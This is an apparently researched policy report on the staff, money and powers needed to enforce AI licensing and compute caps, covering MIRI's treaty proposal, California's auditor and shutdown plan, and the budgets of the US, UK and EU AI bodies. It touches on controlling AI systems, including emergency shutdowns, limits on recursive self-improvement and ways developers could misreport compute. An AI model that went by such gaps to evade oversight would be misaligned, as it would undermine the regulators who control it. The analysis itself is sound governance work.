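# The enforcement capacity that AI licensing and compute caps would need

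## What would enforcing an AI licence or a compute cap involve?

Plans for governing advanced AI often include two kinds of rule. A licensing regime forbids a company to train or release certain AI systems without a regulator's permission. A compute cap legally limits the computation used to train an AI system, or the computing power that one party may assemble. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compared AI companies with drug makers, which cannot approve their own drugs, and with Boeing, which cannot certify its own planes. The closest parallel to a compute cap is the accounting for nuclear material that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks. In all these cases a public body employs people to read filings, visit sites and act against violators, and an AI licence or compute cap would need such people too.

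### Training runs, chips and FLOP

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and a training run is the long computation that adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. Each simple arithmetic operation in that computation counts as one FLOP. Developers run the computation on AI chips, which do enormous numbers of operations at once, and they house the chips in data centres, buildings with the power and cooling that thousands of chips need. Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure their computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW).

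The total for a run is the number of chips, times their speed, times the length of the run. Take 10,000 H100s. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its rated peak for training work. Suppose that the run achieves 40% of this, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so:

10,000 × (0.4 × 10¹⁵) × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is more than the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It also exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

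A developer can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. With 1,000 H100s instead of 10,000, it would still reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 290 days. A limit on total FLOP therefore doesn't determine how much hardware a violator needs, and some drafters add a limit in FLOP per second, which measures the computing power someone has assembled.

### A few companies, or every large group of chips

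A licensing body would mostly deal with companies it already knows. In September 2024, Belfield expected regulators to concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies, each able to carry out one or two frontier training runs a year. That makes 5 to 20 runs a year, few enough for regulators to study each one closely. In Belfield's sketch, a company would first notify the government of a planned run and submit a risk assessment. Later versions of the regime might also make it wait for approval. The company would describe its security against theft, make its data centres subject to usage reports and audits, and submit the finished model to independent tests before release.

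The number of files could well exceed 20. Developers keep training a model after the main run, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, counts that later training towards its threshold. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must also publish a new report for each substantially modified model. A licensing body that copied this rule would have to decide how many updates should get a full review.

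Enforcing a compute cap, by contrast, means accounting for every group of chips large enough to break the limit, whoever owns it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: keeping declared sites within the rules, following each new chip into a declared site, and finding the existing chips that nobody declared. The third task is the hard one. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a company that owns them, but the facilities it identified house only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking for big sites through public sources, and a government could do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

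Size matters a great deal here. Satellite images reveal data centres above about 10 MW by their cooling plant, whereas the cooling equipment of a 1 MW site looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A 1 MW site holds about 1,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under ten months on the arithmetic above. (The 10 MW figure rests on a single open-source analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more.)

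Licensing only partly avoids this problem. A developer that expects a refusal can choose not to apply, so a licensing body also needs a way to detect large unlicensed runs. Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance, which would move part of the enforcement work to whoever controls chip sales.

### The rules in force in December 2026

Binding rules in the United States and the European Union require AI developers to assess or disclose risks, maintain safety frameworks and report serious incidents. US export controls also require a government licence for certain sales of advanced chips abroad. None of these rules requires a general licence to train or release AI systems, and none caps computation.

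Much of the American regulation is state law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois statutes as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Several bills in Congress would go further, with compulsory audits or powers to suspend a dangerous system, but none had become law by late November, according to *United States*, a summary by the lawyer Tam. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord six technology companies signed with President Trump in September has no penalties and no supervising agency.

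Some observers think the United States already has a de facto licensing system. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and an analysis in Just Security argued that the President could not have imposed it without a statute. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the developer Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) described the controls as a ban on foreign users, but they made the models unavailable to the public altogether, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 as a limited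 preview at the government's request, and widened the release only after the administration agreed.

The Center for American Progress is an advocacy group and a critic of this administration, but OpenAI's own statements partly confirm the events it cites, which show that the government can delay a release. A general licence would also need criteria that apply to every developer and a procedure for meeting them. The administration had still not published its framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a proposal much closer to a general licence, though there is no bill yet. Every AI company would need a public charter, with reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style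 Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

### A power and the ability to use it

Such a law could give the regulator every legal power it needs and still leave it unable to use them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading national AI policies, grades a body's legal authority to investigate, fine and set standards on one scale, and its funding, staffing and expertise on another.

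Enforcement capacity has five components:

- staff, which agencies usually count in full-time equivalents (FTE), one FTE being one person's full-time work for a year;
- expertise, meaning people who understand how developers train and test frontier models;
- access rights to documents, models, chips and buildings;
- money for salaries, computing time, travel and court cases;
- tools, from a secure database to instruments that measure what a chip is doing.

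The law can give inspectors the right to enter a data centre, but that right achieves little if nobody on the team can interpret the logs.

The EU, for example, places extra legal duties on developers whose models pass a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But the developer supplies the FLOP figure, and Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States nor Britain had established an independent technical means of checking such figures. If a company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reported 9 × 10²⁴, the regulator would have legal grounds to act but no technical means of its own to discover the false figure.

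### The six tasks of enforcement

Enforcing an AI licence or a compute cap involves six tasks: identifying whom the rule covers, receiving their declarations, reviewing those declarations, inspecting sites, investigating suspected breaches, and sanctioning violators or shutting their systems down. Each task needs a different mix of staff, expertise, access, money and tools, and licences and caps differ more on some tasks than on others.

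**Identify.** Enforcement starts with a definition of what the rules cover. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists setting precise licensing criteria among the main problems for an American AI agency. The agency would probably have to publish draft criteria for comment, send significant ones to the White House's budget office, and repeat the process as training methods improve. This work requires a fairly small permanent team of lawyers and engineers, whose salaries make up most of the cost. The team needs access to company accounts as well as technical records because rules may depend on both group revenue and training compute, as New York's heavier duties do. A cap also requires a chip registry. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so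 enforcers could count new chips close to where they are made.

**Receiving declarations** is probably the cheapest task. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York had its online registration portal running before its law took effect. Clerks with a database can do most of the work if they have enough legal authority to demand missing entries. Security costs more, because a licence application would describe unreleased models and the defences around them, and both descriptions would be useful to a thief. A licensing body would receive a small number of long files, while a body enforcing a cap would receive short ones constantly, because every sale, move or retirement of a chip changes the record.

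A licensing body needs its best people for review. Belfield models review on the safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, which nuclear operators already have to make. A reviewer who has never trained or tested a frontier model will struggle to notice what such an argument leaves out. Reviewers also need testing software, a budget for computing time, and access to the model, perhaps including its weights (the numbers that training produced). For a sense of scale, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points to METR, a private organisation that evaluates frontier models almost entirely for the risks of autonomous action. METR has 30 staff members for that fairly narrow job. Under a compute cap, reviewers mostly check whether the declared chips, power use and days fit the declared FLOP, which an engineer can do without judging whether the model is dangerous.

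The next step is **inspection** at the data centre. Its cost depends on the number of sites and how many inspector-days (one inspector's work at a site for one day) each takes. Inspectors need a right of entry, a travel budget and enough engineering knowledge to question what the operator shows them. Ansari lists some existing tools, including the billing records and power data that cloud companies already collect, and software that distinguished AI training from other workloads with 95% accuracy. But that accuracy was measured in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work. Power data alone cannot distinguish training from other workloads such as a climate simulation.

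A licensing body could perhaps work within these limits, since it can also question a company's engineers and refuse the licence if their answers don't make sense. Koopmanschap and Barten want much more for a cap: inspectors with continuous physical access at the start, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared computations. They add that enforcement gets more expensive as the threshold falls, because more actors can exceed it.

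An investigation starts with a sign of a possible violation, such as a tip from an employee or an electricity bill that is too high for the declared chips. The enforcement agency needs investigators, forensic accountants and lawyers, with the power to demand records from cloud companies, utilities and banks as well as from the suspect. A customer can split a large job among several cloud providers, so investigators must be able to combine the providers' records. Under a cap, they must also search for undeclared sites, using satellite images and probably help from intelligence agencies. The search becomes much larger if it includes small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, against 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

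Evidence doesn't guarantee a quick decision either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises *New York Times* reporting on Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that US officials suspected of smuggling chips. Commerce Department agents spent months on the case, Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the department handed the matter to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named there, until 23 November 2026. The department says it followed proper procedure. Whatever the reason for the delay, nobody could have predicted it from the number of agents, and a regulator's independence deserves attention alongside the five components.

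Enforcement would involve fining companies that break the rules or shutting down their systems. The regulator would need lawyers who can defend its fines in court against very rich companies, and the fines would need to be large enough to matter to those companies. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest company covered by the state's heavier duties has $500 million in annual revenue, and $3 million is 0.6% of that. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill pending in Congress, would set penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order to slow or stop a system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

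Enforcing an order to stop also requires engineers who can tell whether the operator has obeyed. If they can't tell at a declared site, they can have the power to the whole building cut, which is crude but reliable. They can't do this at a site they haven't found. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would not perform a very large training run without a current cryptographic licence, so a regulator could stop a violator by declining to renew it. Ansari places enforcement features of this kind among the least mature of the 20 hardware mechanisms in that survey. For now, a regulator would have to rely on court orders and people at the site.

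## What do the published proposals assume about their enforcers?

Anyone drafting an AI licence or compute cap has to decide what its enforcers may do, how many there will be, and who will pay them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a prominent cap proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the enforcers' powers in detail but specifies almost nothing about staff or budget. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at every cognitive task. The proposal presents the agreement article by article, with a commentary on each. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

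Scher and colleagues distinguish plans like theirs, which would prevent superintelligence until it is safe to build, from plans to license AI development. They include Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) in the first group, and for the second they cite *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues.

They oppose licensing partly because they think nobody, including regulators, knows how to make very advanced AI safe. They would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they propose limiting computation instead.

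### A cap that starts at 16 chips

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs alone. Developers could keep the models they already have, but they couldn't use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

These thresholds are low. The ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold, and would have blocked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025 that was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP at that time. They set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and because developers get more out of each FLOP every year.

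A second limit would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab has. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could break the approval rule by reaching 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and break the ban, according to estimates by Scher and colleagues. They assume that the chips run at half their peak speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the operations an H100 can do per second.

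Clusters of that size are hard to find. If power use scales down evenly, 16 H100-equivalents draw only about 16 kilowatts, far too little to detect in satellite images. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They aren't sure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They expect their own limit of 16 to be challenging to enforce, and they didn't set it lower partly because lower limits are even less feasible.

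Satellites would therefore do little of this work. Governments would require owners to report their clusters, go through chip distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and send the police after suspected smugglers. The number of people each country would need for this depends on how many owners don't report their clusters, and Scher and colleagues expect some to refuse.

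The cap would also get harder to enforce if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP using only about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in 27 days by the arithmetic above. The agreement therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

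Enforcing the research ban is a separate job with its own staff. Every country would create or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise those who do banned work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor who employs them, and sit as auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, while the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. Covering the larger group would take far more work, but they don't say which group officials should cover or how often officials should interview researchers.

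### What the inspectors could do

The agreement is most specific about access. Before a training run in the middle band starts, the developer's government would have to report it, along with all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw something worrying.

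This could take a great deal of inspectors' time. On the same assumptions as before, a monitored site with 1,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²² FLOP in less than three hours, and so complete several a day. Reading the code and sampling the data could easily take longer than the training. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the technical body could give safe categories of work, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, a presumption of approval. How much this would help depends on how many runs fall into those categories, and the commentary on the rule includes no estimate of even the total number of runs.

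The approval also requires unusual skill. Inspectors would check that the training code uses only techniques from an approved list. A developer could disguise a new method as an old one, so an inspector would need to know the field about as well as the developer does. Few people know it that well, and Scher and colleagues report a common belief that only some hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.

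A halt might itself ease the shortage, though, because it would put many AI researchers out of work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs after the Cold War, as a precedent for keeping AI researchers out of banned projects. These researchers would also be obvious candidates for inspection jobs, if governments could pay them enough and trust them.

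Once chips are in a declared site, inspectors would have the right to verify continuously how the chips are used. The permitted methods are largely the ones Koopmanschap and Barten want, including reporting functions built into the chips. Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear power plants, which each have two resident inspectors, as a precedent, but they don't use that ratio to estimate, even roughly, how many inspectors data centres would need.

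The rights are also weaker at the large clusters owned by military and intelligence agencies, where the agreement would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. This makes governments more likely to sign, but inspectors would see least at the sites where a government could most easily hide a secret project.

For suspected sites outside the declared system, the agreement has challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits prompted by credible information. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and each country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year. The two versions of the text differ on who decides:

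- Under the treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a majority of a 15-member Executive Council could order an inspection.
- Under the later agreement, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and both have to consent.

Under the later rule, either of the two leading AI powers could veto an inspection of its own territory, and hiring more inspectors wouldn't change that. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services, which would run independent verification efforts and receive everything the technical body learns. That may be enough for the United States and China to watch each other, but a third country that suspected one of them would have much less evidence.

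### What happens when there are too few inspectors

An understaffed enforcer can let through things it hasn't checked or hold up things that are harmless. The drafters first wrote a rule that risked the former, then one that risked the latter. In the treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a run in the middle band counted as approved if the international agency didn't respond within 30 days, although the agency could give notice that it needed longer. In the later agreement, a lack of response doesn't count as approval, and the run waits until both inspectors have signed.

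Other provisions work the same way. If the technical body can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off. If nobody can monitor a chip factory, it has to stop making AI chips. A small inspectorate could therefore still prevent a lot of dangerous training, at least at sites it knows about, because companies would have to wait whenever it fell behind.

This is a strength of the design, and it partly explains how someone could write a cap without a staffing plan. But someone still has to confirm that switched-off chips stay off, which would again take inspectors or a trusted technical substitute. Idle data centres are also extremely expensive, so companies and governments would press the technical body to approve things faster, and an understaffed body could respond by checking less. The agreement sets no minimum standard for how thorough a check must be, so this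 could be hard for outsiders to notice.

### Who would employ the enforcers, and who would pay

The treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create an International Superintelligence Agency, which would carry out most inspections itself. Scher and colleagues wanted to centralise only what was necessary, so their Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, set the standards and coordinate, while member countries, above all the United States and China, would do much of the inspecting.

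Most of the enforcers would therefore be national officials. A headcount for the technical body, if there were one, would leave out the American and Chinese inspectors at training sites, the domestic agencies that police research, and the investigators who look for hidden chips. Each country would have to pay for those people from its own budget.

The agreement gives its technical body seven divisions, covering chip tracking, verification of chip use, research controls, information, technical reviews, administration and law. A Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and can create or close divisions. Member countries send representatives to the research division. The article that creates the body does not set a staff number, a salary scale or any rule about recruiting.

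The drafters name a source of money but no amount. Under the earlier treaty, every member country would have contributed to the International Superintelligence Agency on a scale derived from the one the United Nations uses. The agency would therefore have depended on many governments, most of them with little at stake in frontier AI. Under the later agreement, only the members of the Executive Council would fund the Coalition Technical Body. At first, these would be the United States and China, the two countries it most needs to check. They would also set the budget, and since the Council decides by consensus, either country could block an increase.

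Several large costs have no estimates. The technical body would test models and lead research into better verification tools. It would also need computing power of its own, or access to someone else's, to rerun declared computations. Small clusters might have to move into larger data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could do this through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, and it would then owe the owners compensation.

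### The first 120 days

Every country would have only 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, move them into declared sites, and submit a register with locations and, where available, serial numbers. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. There are about 20 million frontier AI chips in the world, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a chip usually lasts a few years, so handling the approvals alone would take steady work.

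The technical body would need trained people and secure databases on the day the first register arrived, and inspectors who could accompany national authorities during the moves. The article that sets up the body includes no period for hiring them. Scher and colleagues do discuss whether 120 days is enough to locate and move the chips. They think governments could locate large data centres in days or weeks, but that the moves could take longer because some countries might have to build new capacity first. They also describe a staged alternative, with 10 days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 days for those above 10,000, and so on for smaller sites. This would let the enforcers begin with a few big sites, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would also give governments more time to hide chips.

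MIRI's better answer is that countries could have experienced staff before the 120 days begin, because it doesn't expect them to adopt the whole agreement at once. In the path it considers plausible, the United States and China first track chips at home and start research on verification. They then exchange information about powerful systems and notify each other of large runs, and later test inspection methods together before signing binding limits. If they instead signed in a hurry after a disaster, which MIRI also regards as a possible trigger for action, they would not have staff with that experience.

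### California's licensed auditors

The American proposals of late 2026 are much more modest, and they assume a different kind of enforcer. California's proposals come closest to a licensing regime, although the state would license auditors rather than models. They matter beyond the state because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

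In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that his administration had prepared with four outside experts (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards, and independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and release. The state could also order the shutdown of a dangerous system and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

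The auditors would do most of the technical work, so the state would not have to hire dozens of people who can test a frontier model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, says that the auditors would turn the state's standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models, and give the regulator unredacted findings. Developers would pay the auditors, which would spare taxpayers most of the cost.

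Under this arrangement, auditors may go easy on the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). To address this, the recommendations say California could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or technical skill, and would consider assigning auditors to companies itself.

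Both remedies return work to the state. An official has to be fairly competent technically to judge whether an auditor is. Someone also has to read the unredacted findings and notice when they lack substance. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, but faster reporting is of little use unless someone is on duty to act on the reports.

The shutdown power would need the most skilled staff. As UA.News describes it, an order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the system. It would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. State officials would have to understand a technical emergency within hours and be ready to defend their decision in court soon afterwards. California's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order, so it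 too would need access to AI expertise.

Under the cap on recursive self-improvement, developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. To check this figure, a regulator would have to separate automated research from everything else running on the same chips, and power data isn't enough to do this. An auditor with access to a company's internal logs might manage it, if the company hasn't falsified them.

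The announced recommendations include one new source of money, a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. But it would fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing service, rather than the officials who supervise the auditors. According to Saxena (2026), in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill, and he wants it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. The legislature doesn't return until 7 December, which leaves lawmakers about 16 days to consider a shutdown power, a licensing system for auditors and the staff that both would need.

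US Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. It would override only state AI laws that are less strict, so California's enforcers could keep applying a stricter state law alongside the federal one.

### Powers and resources side by side

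The table compares the two versions of the MIRI text with California's recommendations as the state and the press have described them.

| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues | California, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | None | None in the article creating the body | None among the announced recommendations |
| Annual budget | No total | No total in that article | None among the announced recommendations |
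| Source of money | All member countries, on a scale derived from the UN's | Executive Council members, at first the US and China | Developers pay auditors; a surcharge funds CalCompute |
| Hiring | A Director-General can create divisions; no rules on pay | A Director-General can create divisions; no rules on pay in that article | The state licenses private auditors and can revoke licences |
| Inspection rights | Continuous checks at declared sites; 20 challenge inspections per country a year, by majority vote | Continuous checks at declared sites; 20 challenge inspections per country a year, with US and Chinese consent | Auditors get access to models throughout development and report to the state |
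| Start-up time | Chip registers due within 120 days | Chip registers due within 120 days | Governor wants a law within 30 days |

The MIRI texts specify powers more fully than resources. They set numbers for the training thresholds, the size of a cluster, the notice required to move a chip, the hours before a site must open to inspectors, and the inspections a country can receive. They also suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an international airport, but they give no comparable figure for how many inspectors there would be. The evidence is weaker for California, since a bill or a budget request could still supply the missing figures.

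### Can the staffing wait?

Scher and colleagues have a reasonable defence, because they expect a real agreement to leave many details to annexes. They point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. A treaty that fixed the number of inspectors would soon be out of date, and amending a treaty is slow. The treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also comes with a warning that its drafters are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that its numbers are guesses.

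The nuclear comparison has limits. The IAEA began work in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty's negotiators could give the job to an organisation that already had staff. No such organisation exists for AI, according to a note in the earlier treaty. An annex can settle how an existing inspectorate will work at a new kind of site, but it can't create an inspectorate in 120 days.

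It is also odd that Scher and colleagues don't estimate staffing, since they kept their best guesses about everything else in the text to make the agreement feel concrete. A rough range for the number of inspectors in the commentary would have served the same purpose. They argue there that the plan is feasible, mostly because big data centres are hard to hide and few companies make the chips. Those are good reasons to think that enough enforcers could succeed, but feasibility also depends on whether governments could recruit that many.

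The usual defence of a domestic bill without a dollar figure is that the money comes later, and American legislators do commonly create a power in one law and fund it in an annual budget. But that funding may be small. The federal centre that tests AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

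Some decisions about resources can't wait for a budget. A federal agency generally needs a statute before it can keep the fees it charges or pay specialists above the normal civil-service scale. The law also has to set the date when companies' duties begin, which determines how long the agency has to hire. A bill can leave out the headcount without much harm, but if it also leaves out these three things, the agency may need a second law before it can recruit the people who would enforce the first.

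## What staff, money and powers do today's AI bodies have?

Governments already employ some of the people these plans would need. The United States, Britain and the European Union each have a public body whose staff study frontier models, and New York and California have offices that apply state AI laws. Britain's body probably has the largest technical team, but it can't compel companies to do anything. The EU body has strong legal powers but a much smaller technical team. The American body has a small budget and no powers over companies, although most of the leading developers are in the United States.

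### Four figures for the American centre

The American body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The annual budget figures of $10 million and $15 million describe money it has, unlike the $20 million and $100 million also mentioned in discussions of its budget.

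Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' computer systems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million by spreading the loan over two years. When the loan runs out, annual funding will return to $10 million unless Congress raises it.

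The $20 million is in H.R. 9363, a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill would authorise the spending, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Transformer reports that House appropriators had set a ceiling of $20 million and that a procedural rule kept the committee from exceeding it, so the figure is not an estimate of what the centre needs.

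Obernolte himself thinks the centre will need "closer to $100 million a year". He proposed that sum in an amendment, but withdrew the amendment because he didn't think anyone could yet know exactly what the centre would need. His figure, the highest of the four, is therefore an informed guess. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, expects that with $20 million the centre would do roughly what it does now, but slightly more of it and slightly better.

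A second proposal, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre and give it the new job of licensing and overseeing the private organisations that audit AI models. Obernolte drafted it with Representative Lori Trahan. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft stalled because most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws, and its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

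The American centre's headcount is less clear than its budget. The British institute had about 250 people in August 2025, and Transformer reports that it has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, which would give the centre at most about 80. This estimate is rough because the British headcount is about a year older than Transformer's comparison, and some staff have left the American centre since. Three senior officials were also due to move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

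The centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. People in Washington widely regard its technical staff as among the best in the city.

### Why the British institute has "six" or "eight" times as much

Press comparisons of funding for the American centre and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) seem to conflict. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the American centre's funding, while the Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The Associated Press story also ran in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

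The difference probably comes from the American figure. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million appropriation, so its ratio of eight to one implies a British budget of $80 million. If Transformer used its own figure of $15 million, which includes the loan, its ratio of almost six to one implies a little under $90 million. This range is inferred from press ratios, not taken from an official budget, and exchange rates could move it by several million dollars. It suggests that $20 million a year would give the American centre about a quarter of AISI's budget, and that $100 million would give it slightly more than AISI has.

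About 90 of AISI's roughly 250 people were technical staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. They included Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. If AISI has six times the money and a little over three times the staff, it has nearly twice as much to spend per employee. This matters because testers can't do much without computing time, which is expensive.

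The results seem to reflect this. OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none from the American centre. (The American centre may have found some and reported them privately. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.)

AISI has no regulatory powers, and Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act for it to enforce. It works through influence instead, by contributing findings to regulators' work and cooperating with the National Cyber Security Centre, which protects British computer systems.

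### The EU AI Office: 145 people, 38 of them in AI safety

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models since 2 August 2026. These models can do many tasks, and they include all the frontier models in this comparison. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office can also interview a company's staff during an investigation and cut the company off from the EU market.

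The European Commission's AI Office has 145 staff, but only about half work on enforcement. According to a Commission official, 34 people work in the regulation and compliance team, 38 in the AI safety team, and 73 in four other teams (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Other counts differ slightly. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gives 71 for the two enforcement teams together. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

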